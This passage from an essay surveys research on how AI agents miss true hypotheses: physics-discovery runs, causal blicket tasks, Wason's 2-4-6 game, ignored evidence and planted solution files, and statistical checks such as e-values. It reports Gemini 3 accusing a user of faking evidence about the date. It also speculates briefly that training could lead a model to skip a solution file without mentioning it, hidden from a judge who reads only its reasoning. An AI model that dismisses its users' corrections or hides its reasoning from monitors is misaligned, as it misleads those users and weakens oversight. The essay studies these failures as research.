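Claude Opus 4.7 then read the transcripts of 50 failed runs, 30 of its own and 20 of GPT-5.5's, and assigned each one a main cause from a list that the researchers had written. These were all the runs by the two models that missed the accuracy threshold on the 11 public worlds. It put 15 of the 50 failures down mainly to not considering the right kind of law. It blamed ten on numerical trouble when particles passed close together and nine on experiments that could not tell rival laws apart. The other 16 had various causes, such as code that did not match the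 agent's own explanation. A second classification recorded the stage at which each run went wrong:

| Stage of the failure | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 3 | 5 |
| Missed the relevant signal in the data | 1 | 0 |
| Saw the signal but drew the wrong inference | 10 | 5 |
| Met a contradiction and did not act on it | 8 | 2 |
| Had the right idea but wrote the wrong code | 8 | 8 |

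Only the eight runs in the first row were clearly missing a hypothesis, so at least seven of the 15 runs counted earlier must have gone wrong at a later stage.

These counts are rough because Opus 4.7 was classifying its own failures as well as another model's, and it had to choose a single cause even when several contributed. The analysis also leaves out runs that predicted well using the wrong law. In a world with an unusual form of gravity, for example, a model called Qwen3.5 submitted the ordinary inverse-square law. Its predictions of new trajectories were almost perfect, but its explanation scored only 5 out of 10.

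The clearest case is the dark-matter world, where the agent sees 20 masses and ten more are invisible. Across ten runs in total, the two strongest models never proposed hidden masses. Opus 4.7 made the visible masses pull harder, which matched the motion of distant particles. GPT-5.5 replaced the visible sources with a general pull towards the centre, or with background particles on orbits fixed in advance. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration near the masses that was 6.7 times larger than the visible ones could explain, and attributed it to noise and the chaotic effects of close encounters.

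Dark matter is a standard idea in astronomy, so the models' training data surely covered it, but they didn't include it among the candidate explanations for the data they were given. Ten runs are too few to show that they would never propose it. If hidden masses had a 26% chance of coming up in each run, they would still be absent from all ten about 5% of the time.

In another world, the sources belong to three hidden species that act on the test particles with strengths of +1, +3 and −2. All ten runs submitted a law that gave every source the same strength. But in two of them, Opus 4.7 had worked out from the data that the strengths differed and then discarded the result as overfitting, so in those runs the hypothesis was underweighted. In one run, GPT-5.5 fitted four laws in a row whose errors levelled off at about the same high value, and it still did not try a different kind of law.

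Two runs by Opus 4.7 in the world with the alternating force show how the choice of experiment can keep a model from ever considering a hypothesis. The runs differed only in the random seed. In one, the model noticed that the particles' velocities oscillated, asked for measurements over longer times and found the law in four rounds. In the other, it first guessed a force that is constant in time and falls off with distance, and then measured over shorter and shorter times. The force hardly changes over such short times, so the true law and the guess predict almost the same motion, and the measurements could not separate them. The model became confident and submitted its guess after five of its 16 rounds. This is the two-lever problem from earlier, except that no danger kept the model from taking the informative action.

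*NewtonBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, changes known laws less drastically. According to Wiemann and colleagues, its 324 tasks alter the parameters of familiar laws in 12 areas of physics but keep their general form. The best models solved only about 30% of the complex tasks, and slight noise in the measurements halved their performance. These failures are less likely to come from a missing kind of law, since the agent already knows the right family of laws and has to find the right member of it.

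### Causal rules that models resist

Developmental psychologists study how children learn about causes with a *blicket detector*, a machine that switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The rule can be disjunctive, meaning that any one blicket is enough, or conjunctive, meaning that all the blickets have to be on the machine together.

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave this problem to language models. The models reliably inferred disjunctive rules but struggled with conjunctive ones, even when the evidence for the conjunctive rule was equally strong or stronger. The bias persisted across model families, sizes and prompts. The models' inferences resembled those of human adults, who have a similar bias that young children largely lack. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from the models'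 training data.

With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two rules, so there are 32 hypotheses. Suppose an agent tests each object alone and nothing happens. Those four tests rule out every disjunctive hypothesis that includes at least one blicket. If the machine then switches on with all four objects on it, the rule must be conjunctive, and the blickets could be any of the 11 sets of two or more objects. A learner that gave conjunctive rules no prior probability would have no hypothesis left after these five tests. If it had given them even a small prior probability, it would be certain that the rule was conjunctive, because the tests rule out every disjunctive hypothesis.

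Some test results fit more than one rule. If an agent first places two objects on the machine together and the machine switches on, either object alone might be enough, or the machine might need both. An agent that expects disjunctive rules may accept the first explanation and stop testing.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, ran a version in which people and models chose their own tests and decided when to stop. There were always four objects, two of which were blickets. The table gives the number of trials in which each found both the right objects and the right rule:

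| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Human adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally remained below the top humans on conjunctive rules, but no model could have beaten this group, which they define as the participants who got everything right. The bias also does not fully explain the weaker models' low scores, since conjunctive rules take more tests to pin down. When a model chose the wrong objects, it was usually wrong about only one.

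GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by sampling explicit hypotheses from the model and eliminating those that the evidence contradicted. Once sampled, a conjunctive rule that fits every observation stays on the list, however little probability the model would normally give it. The method can help only if the model generates the right rule at least occasionally, so its success suggests that the model gave the rule too little weight rather than leaving it out entirely.

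In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis harder to find by changing the rule partway through the experiment. The instructions for their agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described conjunctive and disjunctive rules but did not mention that a rule might change. In one version, a second model monitored the agent's progress. If a rule worked for a while and then stopped working, this monitor sent the agent a message that the rule appeared to have changed, with new steps for investigating. The monitors kept agents from committing too early to the outdated rule, although most of the gain in accuracy came from a separate component that organised the agent's work into stages. The designers had written the missing hypothesis into the monitor in advance, so the experiment shows that a model can use such a hypothesis once it has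 it, but gives little evidence about whether the model would have found it.

### Tests that cannot prove a guess wrong

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "each number is two more than the last" might test 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. That triple fits both rules, so the test doesn't help tell them apart. Testing 1, 2, 10 would refute the guess, because it fits the hidden rule but not the guessed one. Only six of Wason's 29 participants named the right rule on their first attempt.

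In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 11 language-model configurations, counting the same model with and without its reasoning mode as two. In each of 80 games, a configuration saw a triple that fitted at least four plausible rules and had 45 turns to state a guess, test a triple and hear whether it fitted. The researchers then compared how many of the tested triples fitted the model's current guess with how many did not, so that a yes would contradict it.

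All 11 models favoured triples that fit their guess at the rule. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B proposed one triple that did not fit its guess for every seven that did, and it found the rule in 41% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed two that did not fit for every three that did, and it found the rule in 73%. Longer reasoning did not correct this bias. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B proposed triples that did not fit its guess more often, but it found the rule in only 33% of games.

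An old objection to calling this behaviour confirmation bias is that testing a triple that fits the guess can be informative, because the triple may well fail if the true rule is narrower than the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and chose mostly broad rules, for which the useful tests are those outside the guess. The ratio is a sensible measure for their game but would be a poor one for a learner whose guesses tend to be too broad.

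Two prompts taken from research on people raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% across the six configurations with a reasoning mode switched on. The first is an instruction to propose a triple that is opposite to the previous one in some respect. The second is an instruction to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Across the five configurations without a reasoning mode switched on, the first prompt raised the average from 19% to 25%, while the second lowered it to 13%.

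Neither prompt contains any information about the hidden rule, so a model that found the rule only after receiving a prompt must already have been able to propose it. Its earlier tests had probably failed to produce the evidence that would have led it to the rule. This does not explain every failure, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still missed the rule in 22% of games with the prompts.

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to test this way without a prompt, by having them imitate the tests that a model had proposed under the first prompt. A small model that imitated a larger one almost tripled its success rate. Trained models also improved on blickets, but did less well than with a prompt written for that task. The training also helped the small model correct its mistakes in mathematics. Given up to five more tries after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, compared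 with 33% before the training. The gains for a larger model were small enough to be due to chance.

### Evidence that agents see and do not use

An agent may run the right test and still not learn from it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues studied this in more than 25,000 runs of agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The tasks covered eight scientific domains. Some tasks required the agent to follow a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required it to discover something hidden, such as which ions were in a solution or how the resistors in a circuit were connected.

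For a sample of these runs, Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step of the agent's written reasoning as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, and marked how the steps depended on one another. In 68% of the runs, the agent gathered evidence and then did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models under study, but its labels agreed with human labels about 96% of the time on a set of 25 runs.

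The 68% figure is the share of runs in which agents left evidence unused, not the share of evidence they ignored. Unused evidence does not always do harm. It was most common in the procedural tasks, at 82% of runs, yet the best agents came close to a perfect score on those tasks when they had detailed guidance. In the tasks that required discovery, the rate was lower, at 60% of runs, but the damage was greater. Even the best agent scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the ion task and of a task about identifying molecules.

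An agent that skips evidence can fail to reach the true hypothesis even with a good prior, and giving it more of the right evidence may not help. Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through an earlier successful run. One or two correct steps were enough to improve results in procedural tasks, such as building a machine-learning model, but in the discovery tasks agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution.

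*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) describes a similar failure in simulated regulatory networks, where agents had to diagnose a hidden fault and restore the healthy state. Agents could repair systems they could not explain, and some gathered the evidence needed to identify the cause but did not use it in their conclusions. An evaluator who checked only whether the repair worked would have missed these failures.

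In *CausalGame* (2026), the hypothesis that agents leave out is often about how the evidence was produced. In one game, the agent designs drones but sees only those that survive. Damage that brings drones down never appears in the data, and the damage seen on many survivors may be harmless. An agent that does not consider this selection can update carefully on everything it sees and still improve the wrong part. None of the agents tested showed reliable causal thinking.

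Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, took three benchmarks for software agents and placed the complete solution to each task where the agent would probably come across it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, the solution was a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. Agents saw it in 79–81% of runs and opened or ran it in 37–50%. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, gpt-oss-120b read in 98% of runs that a certain command "returns the complete solution to this task", but used the command in 0.5%.

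Another language model examined the agents' reasoning in the runs where they had seen the solution but not used it, and found no case in which an agent rejected the solution because it suspected a trap. In a few cases, at most 5% on any benchmark, the agent said it preferred its own approach. Most often, the agent never mentioned the solution. For gpt-oss-120b, this happened in 50% of these runs on Terminal-Bench, 78% on AppWorld and 97% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. In most of the remaining cases, it mentioned the solution only in passing.

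The agents could use a solution when something drew their attention to it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened the file in 37% of runs by default, and in 53% when a message just after the file appeared prompted it to consider whether anything it had seen might be relevant. When the task included an instruction to run the file, it did so in 95%. More reasoning also raised the default rate, from 11% at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. The model could therefore easily represent and accept the hypothesis "this file would finish my task", but in many runs the hypothesis never came up.

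However, a file containing the answer is an awkward test of curiosity, because using it might look like cheating. Training that discourages cheating could lead a model to pass over the file without comment, and a judge who read only the written reasoning would not detect this. The effect of extra reasoning is some evidence against this explanation, but it is not conclusive. Results on the original Terminal-Bench, which had no planted solution, are stronger evidence that the problem is general. The prompt that led agents to open the file most often told them to investigate everything they found, and it also produced the best results on the original benchmark, raising the share of tasks solved from 40% to 44.5%.

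Engländer and colleagues also tried three kinds of training intended to make agents respond to unexpected information, including one in which files disappeared and returned partway through a task. None increased the agents' use of the solutions.

### A model that would not believe the date

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described an exchange with Google's Gemini 3 that TechCrunch also reported. The model's training data ended in 2024, and its replies denied that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, its replies accused him of trying to trick it and pointed out supposed signs that the images were AI-generated fakes. He then realised that he had not switched on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the date and produced a reply that agreed with him and apologised.

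Gemini 3 had clearly considered the true hypothesis, that the year was 2025, since it argued against it. But a rival hypothesis, that the user was fabricating evidence, predicted convincing articles almost as well. Suppose the model began with odds of 100 to one in favour of fabrication, and each article was 1.2 times as likely if the year was 2025. It would then take about 25 independent articles to reach even odds. A single result from a source the user could not have tampered with might be a thousand times as likely if the year was 2025, which would shift the odds to ten to one in favour of the truth.

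This single anecdote doesn't show how often models reason this way, but it illustrates a case in which a user could do little by presenting more evidence of the same kind. The pattern matters more when a model treats a person's attempt to correct it as possibly part of a test.

### Newer models and unfamiliar games

Most of these results come from older models, and more capable ones now exist. Ríos-García, Jhaveri, Engländer and their colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and progress on such tasks can be fast. GPT-5.4 passed one of Wiemann and colleagues' 22 simulated worlds in five attempts, while its successor GPT-5.5 passed eight.

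The strongest counter-evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with unfamiliar rules that players must work out by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation published it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored below 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Agents that reliably left out unfamiliar rules, or ignored what they observed, could not have reached these scores.

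GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The gap of almost 30 percentage points suggests that the software around a model can greatly affect its score. Ríos-García and colleagues found little effect in their tasks, where the choice between two such setups explained only 1.5% of the variation in success that their statistical model could account for. But they compared two common general-purpose designs, so their result does not rule out large gains from a setup built for a particular model.

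A player of ARC-AGI-3 can expect new rules from the start and is unlikely to already know rules that almost work. The dark-matter world is harder in this respect because ordinary attraction with a larger constant already explained the motion of distant particles. The agents there were also warned that the laws might be different, but they still explained the remaining discrepancies without proposing a hidden mass.

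## How to detect that the true hypothesis is missing

After 100 cycles with 20 failures, the pump controller, whose list of possible failure rates contains only 1% and 5%, favours the 5% rate by more than three trillion to one. The odds could be just as lopsided if the list included the true rate, so the posterior alone can't show that it is missing. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that detecting this requires a check outside the Bayesian calculation.

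Gelman and Shalizi compare a scientist's reliance on Bayesian software to the principal-agent problem in economics, where one person relies on another whose work is hard to monitor. The software, as the agent, assigns probability one to the claim that some hypothesis on its list is exactly true, while the scientist, as the principal, knows that the list is a simplification. Bayesians often reply that a scientist who takes other hypotheses seriously should add them to the list. Gelman and Shalizi answer that, however many models they write down, there are always others they hadn't thought of and couldn't dismiss in advance.

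### Predictive checks

A *predictive check* compares the actual record with records simulated from the model. George Box's version, from 1980, simulates from the prior. The version that Gelman and Shalizi recommend, which follows Donald Rubin's work of 1984, simulates from the posterior. If y is the actual record and θ a hypothesis, a simulated record has the distribution

$$p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid y)=\int p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta$$

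For the controller, this means drawing a failure rate from the posterior (in practice always 5%), simulating 100 cycles at that rate, counting the failures, and repeating. In 1,000 simulations, the highest count would usually be 12, 13 or 14. The real pump failed 20 times, and the chance of 20 or more failures at a 5% rate is about one in ten million. The engineer can therefore reject the whole list without knowing the true rate.

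Adding hypotheses to the list can make the misfit less obvious if the true one is still missing. With an even prior over all rates from 0 to 10%, the posterior would concentrate just below 10%, and the same check would give a chance of about one in 1,000.

The check also depends on which feature of the record the engineer looks at. For example, the pump fails in 5% of ordinary cycles and 90% of storm cycles, but a model might assume 5% in all weather. Over 10,000 cycles with ten storms, the model predicts about 500 failures and the pump typically produces about 508, a difference well within chance. But if the engineer counts only failures during storms, the probability of nine failures in ten storms is about one in 50 billion under the model. Gelman and Shalizi recommend choosing a statistic that is sensitive to the particular error that would do harm, so the engineer must at least suspect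 that weather matters.

In a study of US state legislatures, Gelman and Gary King began with the usual model, in which redrawing districts shifts the advantage towards one party by a constant amount. When they plotted the data, the lines for states with and without redistricting had clearly different slopes, which the model didn't allow. They fitted a new model and found that the main effect of redistricting was to reduce the existing bias, whichever party it favoured. They could not have found this by computing a posterior over the size of a constant shift, because the original model didn't include the hypothesis that redistricting reduces bias.

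Some statisticians object that posterior checks are too weak, because they test the model on data it has already adapted to. Others propose modified versions, but Gelman and Shalizi point out that all sides agree on the purpose, which is to reject a model without needing a specific alternative. With enough data, checks can also reject a model over a trivial error. If a pump really failed in 5.1% of cycles, a model that put the rate at 5% would eventually fail the check, although the difference would hardly matter to anyone running the pump.

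*Sensitivity analysis* is another option. The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) describes it as changing the model slightly and seeing whether the conclusions change. If the engineer adds a 10% rate to the controller's list, the record of 20 failures in 100 cycles favours it over 5% by about 14,000 to one. The new rate is also wrong, but such a large shift shows that the original answer depended on the list. People usually do this informally by trying whatever alternatives come to mind, which helps little if none of them resembles the truth.

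Detecting a bad fit helps only if somebody acts on it. In the simulated-physics experiments described earlier, GPT-5.5 fitted four laws in a row with similarly large errors and still did not try a different kind of law.

### Betting against the learner

If an engineer repeats an ordinary significance test after every cycle, even a correct model will eventually fail by chance. *E-values* avoid this problem by measuring evidence as winnings in a betting game. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes this approach in detail.

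Suppose an auditor starts with £1 and bets against the 5% rate. Before each cycle she stakes all her money. If the pump fails, she gets back four times her stake, and if it works, she gets back 0.84 times her stake. These payouts are the likelihood ratios for 20% against 5%. If the 5% rate is right, her expected return is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so she expects no profit. After n cycles she has

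$$K_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}$$

pounds, where p gives the probabilities under the 5% rate and q those under the rate she is betting on. K_n is an e-value, which means a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis under test is true. A result from 1939 called Ville's inequality limits how often she can be lucky:

$$P\big(K_n\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some } n\big)\le\alpha$$

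If the 5% rate is right, the chance that she ever reaches £1,000 is at most one in 1,000, even if she checks her balance after every cycle indefinitely.

If the pump fails in 20% of cycles, her money grows on average by the KL divergence, 0.14 nats per cycle, and she can expect to reach £1,000 after about 49 cycles. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) traces the interpretation of the divergence as a growth rate to a 1956 report by J. L. Kelly. No other bet would grow her money faster on average at that failure rate, because the likelihood ratio is the best bet when the alternative is known, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains.

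Usually it isn't known. If she bet on a 50% rate instead, she would lose about 5% of her money per cycle, even though the 5% rate is wrong. A small e-value is therefore not evidence that the hypothesis is right. To protect herself against a bad guess, she can divide her first pound evenly among all rates from 0 to 100% and let each share grow or shrink separately. After k failures in n cycles, she has

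$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}{0.05^k\times0.95^{\,n-k}}$$

pounds. After 65 cycles with a typical 13 failures, that is about £1,090, so not knowing the rate costs her only about 16 cycles. To test the controller's whole list, she runs a separate account against each rate on it and reports the lower balance. Here that is the account against 5%, since the 1% rate fits the record even worse.

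These bets don't depend on the controller's prior, so the auditor takes equally long whether that prior is zero or one in a billion. A learner that starts at one in a billion would need about 148 cycles to reach even odds. But the auditor gets no more information from the pump than the learner does. After 49 cycles, the same evidence has raised the learner's odds for the true rate from one in a billion to about one in a million. The alarm is a reason to re-examine the prior, but if the prior was well founded, the learner is right to remain doubtful and nearly every alarm at £1,000 will be false.

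The auditor can also bet against the controller's forecasts to distinguish a small prior from a prior of zero. The log-loss bound described earlier implies that betting on a 20% rate can never turn £1 into more than £1/w if the controller gives that rate a prior of w. With a prior of one in a million, the balance can't pass £1 million, but if the controller excludes the rate, the balance typically passes £1 million after about 94 cycles and reaches more than £2 trillion after 200.

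Sometimes there is no sensible alternative to bet on. Chugg and colleagues give the example of testing whether a string of bits comes from fair coin tosses by compressing it with zip. If zip shortens the string by ten bits, the e-value against fair coin tosses is 2 to the power ten, or about 1,000. This is strong evidence that the bits aren't random, even though zip doesn't describe how they arose. An auditor could likewise reject the controller's list by finding any program that compresses the pump's log more than expected under the controller's own probabilities.

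The bets are too slow to prevent the flood at around cycle 15. After three failures, the auditor has only about £8 by then. Even if she raised the alarm at £20, which corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level, she would typically wait until cycle 21.

### Ensembles that share an assumption

Neural networks that predict how a machine or environment will behave rarely come with a list of hypotheses to test. A popular substitute is a *deep ensemble*, which is a group of networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points. If their predictions disagree, the engineer treats the situation as unfamiliar. The usual formula splits the uncertainty in a prediction into two parts:

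$$\text{total variance}=\underbrace{\text{average of the members' variances}}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\text{variance of the members' means}}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is often a good measure of the uncertainty that more data could reduce. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that this disagreement reflects only the randomness of training, but that this randomness seems to account for most of the reducible uncertainty in its experiments.

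Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal a mistake that every member makes. Suppose a tank takes 10 minutes to fill when a valve is open and 20 minutes when it is closed, and the valve is closed half the time. If the networks have no information about the valve, every well-trained member will predict 15 minutes with a standard deviation of 5. The members won't disagree, and the formula will count the whole effect of the valve as noise.

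Networks in an ensemble can share errors even when they have all the information they need. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble on a curve that wiggled rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and was smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, all the networks smoothed over the wiggles in a similar way, so they disagreed little where they were systematically wrong, and their errors were wrongly counted as noise in the data. The networks were flexible enough to represent the true curve, but training had steered them all towards simpler ones.

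*DEUP* (2021) and *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) both point out that disagreement among ensemble members doesn't capture misspecification. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), the members had different parameters but computed nearly the same function, and they kept agreeing on shifted data where their errors grew. For engineering simulations, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) recommends testing whether the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

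An ensemble is therefore better at detecting unfamiliar values of a known quantity than at detecting that a quantity is missing. If the networks receive the wind speed but have never seen a storm, they may extrapolate differently and disagree when one arrives. If wind speed isn't among their inputs, they will all predict an ordinary cycle even during a storm. Adding more networks won't help detect this, but comparing their predictions with what the pump does will.

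### Planting a known truth

An experimenter can choose the true hypothesis in advance and measure how a language model treats it. For example, the experimenter could simulate a pump whose failures depend on one column of its log, and label that column "seal pressure" in one version, "water use next door" in a second, and "last digit of the serial number of the previous delivery" in a third. The numbers are the same in all three versions, so the evidence is equally strong and only the familiarity of the explanation changes. The experimenter should also include trials where an ordinary cause is true, so that a model can't do well just by proposing strange ones.

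The experimenter then takes three measurements:

1. **How often the model proposes the true cause.** This requires many independent samples. If the cause never appears in 300 samples, the experimenter can be 95% confident that the model proposes it less than 1% of the time.
2. **What probability the model gives the cause once it is on a list.** Dividing the stated odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence gives the prior odds that the model seems to have used.
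3. **How much more evidence it takes to change the model's mind.** The experimenter extends the log step by step and records both the stated probability and the action the model chooses.

Suppose a model is comparing the true cause with one rival, and gives the true cause a probability of 1% after five nats of evidence for it and 60% after ten. Its log odds rose by five, as they should, and extrapolating back to zero evidence gives prior odds of about one in 15,000. If the model instead gives 1% after five nats but only 3% after ten, the same calculation gives prior odds of only about one in 300. But each nat counted for less than a quarter of its proper weight, so the main problem in this case is how the model uses evidence.

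Taken together, the measurements help to separate faults that look the same when an experimenter records only whether the model succeeded:

| Proposes the true cause | Probability once listed | Effect of more evidence | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never | About right | Normal | The search misses it |
| Sometimes | Too low | Normal | Its prior is too small |
| Sometimes | Too low | Weak | The model discounts the evidence |
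| Often | About right | Beliefs change but actions don't | Beliefs don't guide the action |

Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PhysGym*, built part of such a test. They turned 97 physics problems into simulations in which a model chooses input values, sees the output and tries to find the equation. It can run up to 100 experiments. At level 1 the model gets a full description of the problem. Level 2 removes the description of the physical setting, level 3 also removes the meanings of the variables, and level 4 replaces their names with labels such as "var_1". The equation stays the same throughout. The table gives the share of problems each model solved:

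| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 49% | 36% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 63% | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 21% | 22% | 12% |

The first two models lost more than half their successes when they had to rely on experiments alone. On problems with ten or more variables, they succeeded only at level 1. In their successful runs at level 4, they used about 20 experiments on average and proposed fewer than two different equations.

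More background information didn't always help. Chen and colleagues found problems that a model solved at level 3 or 4 but failed at level 1 or 2. A familiar description might have steered the model towards the wrong equation, but some of these reversals could be chance differences between runs.

PhysGym removes clues but doesn't make the truth unfamiliar, and at level 1 a model can in principle derive the answer without experiments. The drop in success therefore reflects both a less helpful prior and the loss of information a model could reason from. PhysGym also doesn't record the probability a model gives the correct equation once someone lists it. The models it tested date from 2025, but interactive physics remained difficult for newer ones. In *PhysMent* (2026), none of seven frontier models exceeded 67% accuracy across 105 simulated scenes, and more rounds of experiments did not reliably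 improve the results.

### Stated beliefs, internal beliefs and actions

The planted-truth test records actions because a model's stated beliefs may not determine what it does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), using gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, in a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They measured its beliefs by asking it questions, such as whether there was a wall to its left, and by training *probes*, small classifiers that estimate a fact about the grid from the model's internal activity.

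In 15 situations, the model's reports about neighbouring walls were always right, while the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. A model may therefore be able to report a belief that a probe fails to find. Okcu and colleagues also warn that, because they obtained the reports by questioning the model separately, a correct report might draw on information that the model didn't use when it chose its move.

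In three cases chosen to illustrate failures, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway. Okcu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger analysis that followed the model's preferred move as it reasoned. The preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the model's six reports about the current state went from right to wrong or wrong to right in only 14 of those changes. In 161 changes, the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those all six reports stayed correct.

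The gap between the model's beliefs and its actions was measured as the value it lost by not choosing the best move, given its estimated beliefs and preferences. This loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, even though the probes located the model less accurately after reasoning. The better actions therefore didn't seem to come from a more precise picture of the grid.

Finding a piece of information inside a model doesn't show that the information controls its behaviour. When Okcu and colleagues edited a model's internal activity along a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random edit of the same size. When they instead added one sentence to its written reasoning, asserting that its second choice was correct, the model changed its preferred move in every case where its confidence was below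 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95%.

These results come from one small model that could see the whole grid, so no hypothesis about the grid was missing. Probes could still help in a planted-truth test. If the model never mentions the true cause, a probe might show whether the model's internal activity differs between logs with that cause and logs without it. But the experimenter has to know the cause to train the probe, so the method is hard to use for a hypothesis that nobody has thought of.

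### Differences that leave no trace

These checks work only if the true hypothesis and the learner's hypotheses make different predictions about something that has been observed. An auditor who bets on "5% in ordinary weather, 90% in storms" against "5% in all weather" still has £1 after a million calm cycles. Likewise, no check of the lever agent's forecasts can show whether it is right to avoid lever B, because it always pulls lever A.

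Comparing a model with its rivals doesn't necessarily reveal that it is wrong. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba shows that even decision-makers who are willing to switch models can keep a wrong one despite infinite data and many rivals, including the correct model. Whether the wrong model persists depends on how accurately it predicts the outcomes that arise in equilibrium and how tightly its prior is concentrated around that equilibrium. A simple wrong model with a tightly concentrated prior can be harder to displace than a complex correct one.

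We can learn even less from a record of beliefs than from a record of forecasts and outcomes. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, considers an analyst who sees many people's shared prior and their posteriors after each has received one piece of evidence, but doesn't know how likely they thought each piece of evidence was. If there are finitely many hypotheses and the prior gives all of them positive probability, any set of posteriors is consistent with Bayes' rule.

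In Molavi's example, applied to the pump, the engineers first consider a cracked seal and a worn bearing equally likely. After inspecting the pump, a quarter of them give the cracked seal a probability of 80% and the rest are certain of it. The average probability of a cracked seal has risen from 50% to 95%, which looks like a clear failure of the martingale test described earlier. But every engineer could still have updated correctly if they had all mistakenly given a probability of about 44% to an inspection result that would have proved the bearing was worn, and that never occurred.

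In *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025), Molavi states the condition more generally. A sequence of beliefs is consistent with Bayesian updating if the prior contains a "grain" of the average posterior, meaning that the prior is a mixture of the average posterior and some other distribution. This condition rules out a belief that rises from zero. When the possible values have no upper limit, it also rules out posteriors that give much more weight to extreme values than the prior did.

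A model that seems to discount evidence might be updating badly, or it might suspect that the log is unreliable, as Gemini 3 suspected the news articles about the date. To narrow this down, the experimenter can make a cracked seal the true cause in a random 30% of trials, and tell the model both this figure and how likely each log is under each cause. The model's final probability for a cracked seal should then average 30% over many trials, however strong the evidence is. If it doesn't, the model has either made a mistake in updating or not accepted what it was told. Because the prompt names the cracked seal, the experimenter has to test separately how often the model would have thought of it unprompted.

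## Ways of learning that allow for a missing hypothesis

When a check rejects every hypothesis on the pump controller's list, neither Bayes' rule nor SafeBayes can supply a new one. Some learning methods are designed for an incomplete list. They either reserve some probability for hypotheses added later or use less specific hypotheses, which are more likely to include the truth.

### A share of probability for "something else"

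The *catch-all* is the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) explains that the philosopher Abner Shimony used it in 1970 to represent open-mindedness in science. It satisfies Cromwell's rule in one step, since the truth must be either on the list or in the catch-all.

Suppose the controller gives 45% each to the 1% and 5% failure rates and 10% to "something else", and the pump then fails in two of ten cycles. If τ is the prior of the catch-all and x(E) is the probability it gives to the evidence E, Bayes' rule becomes

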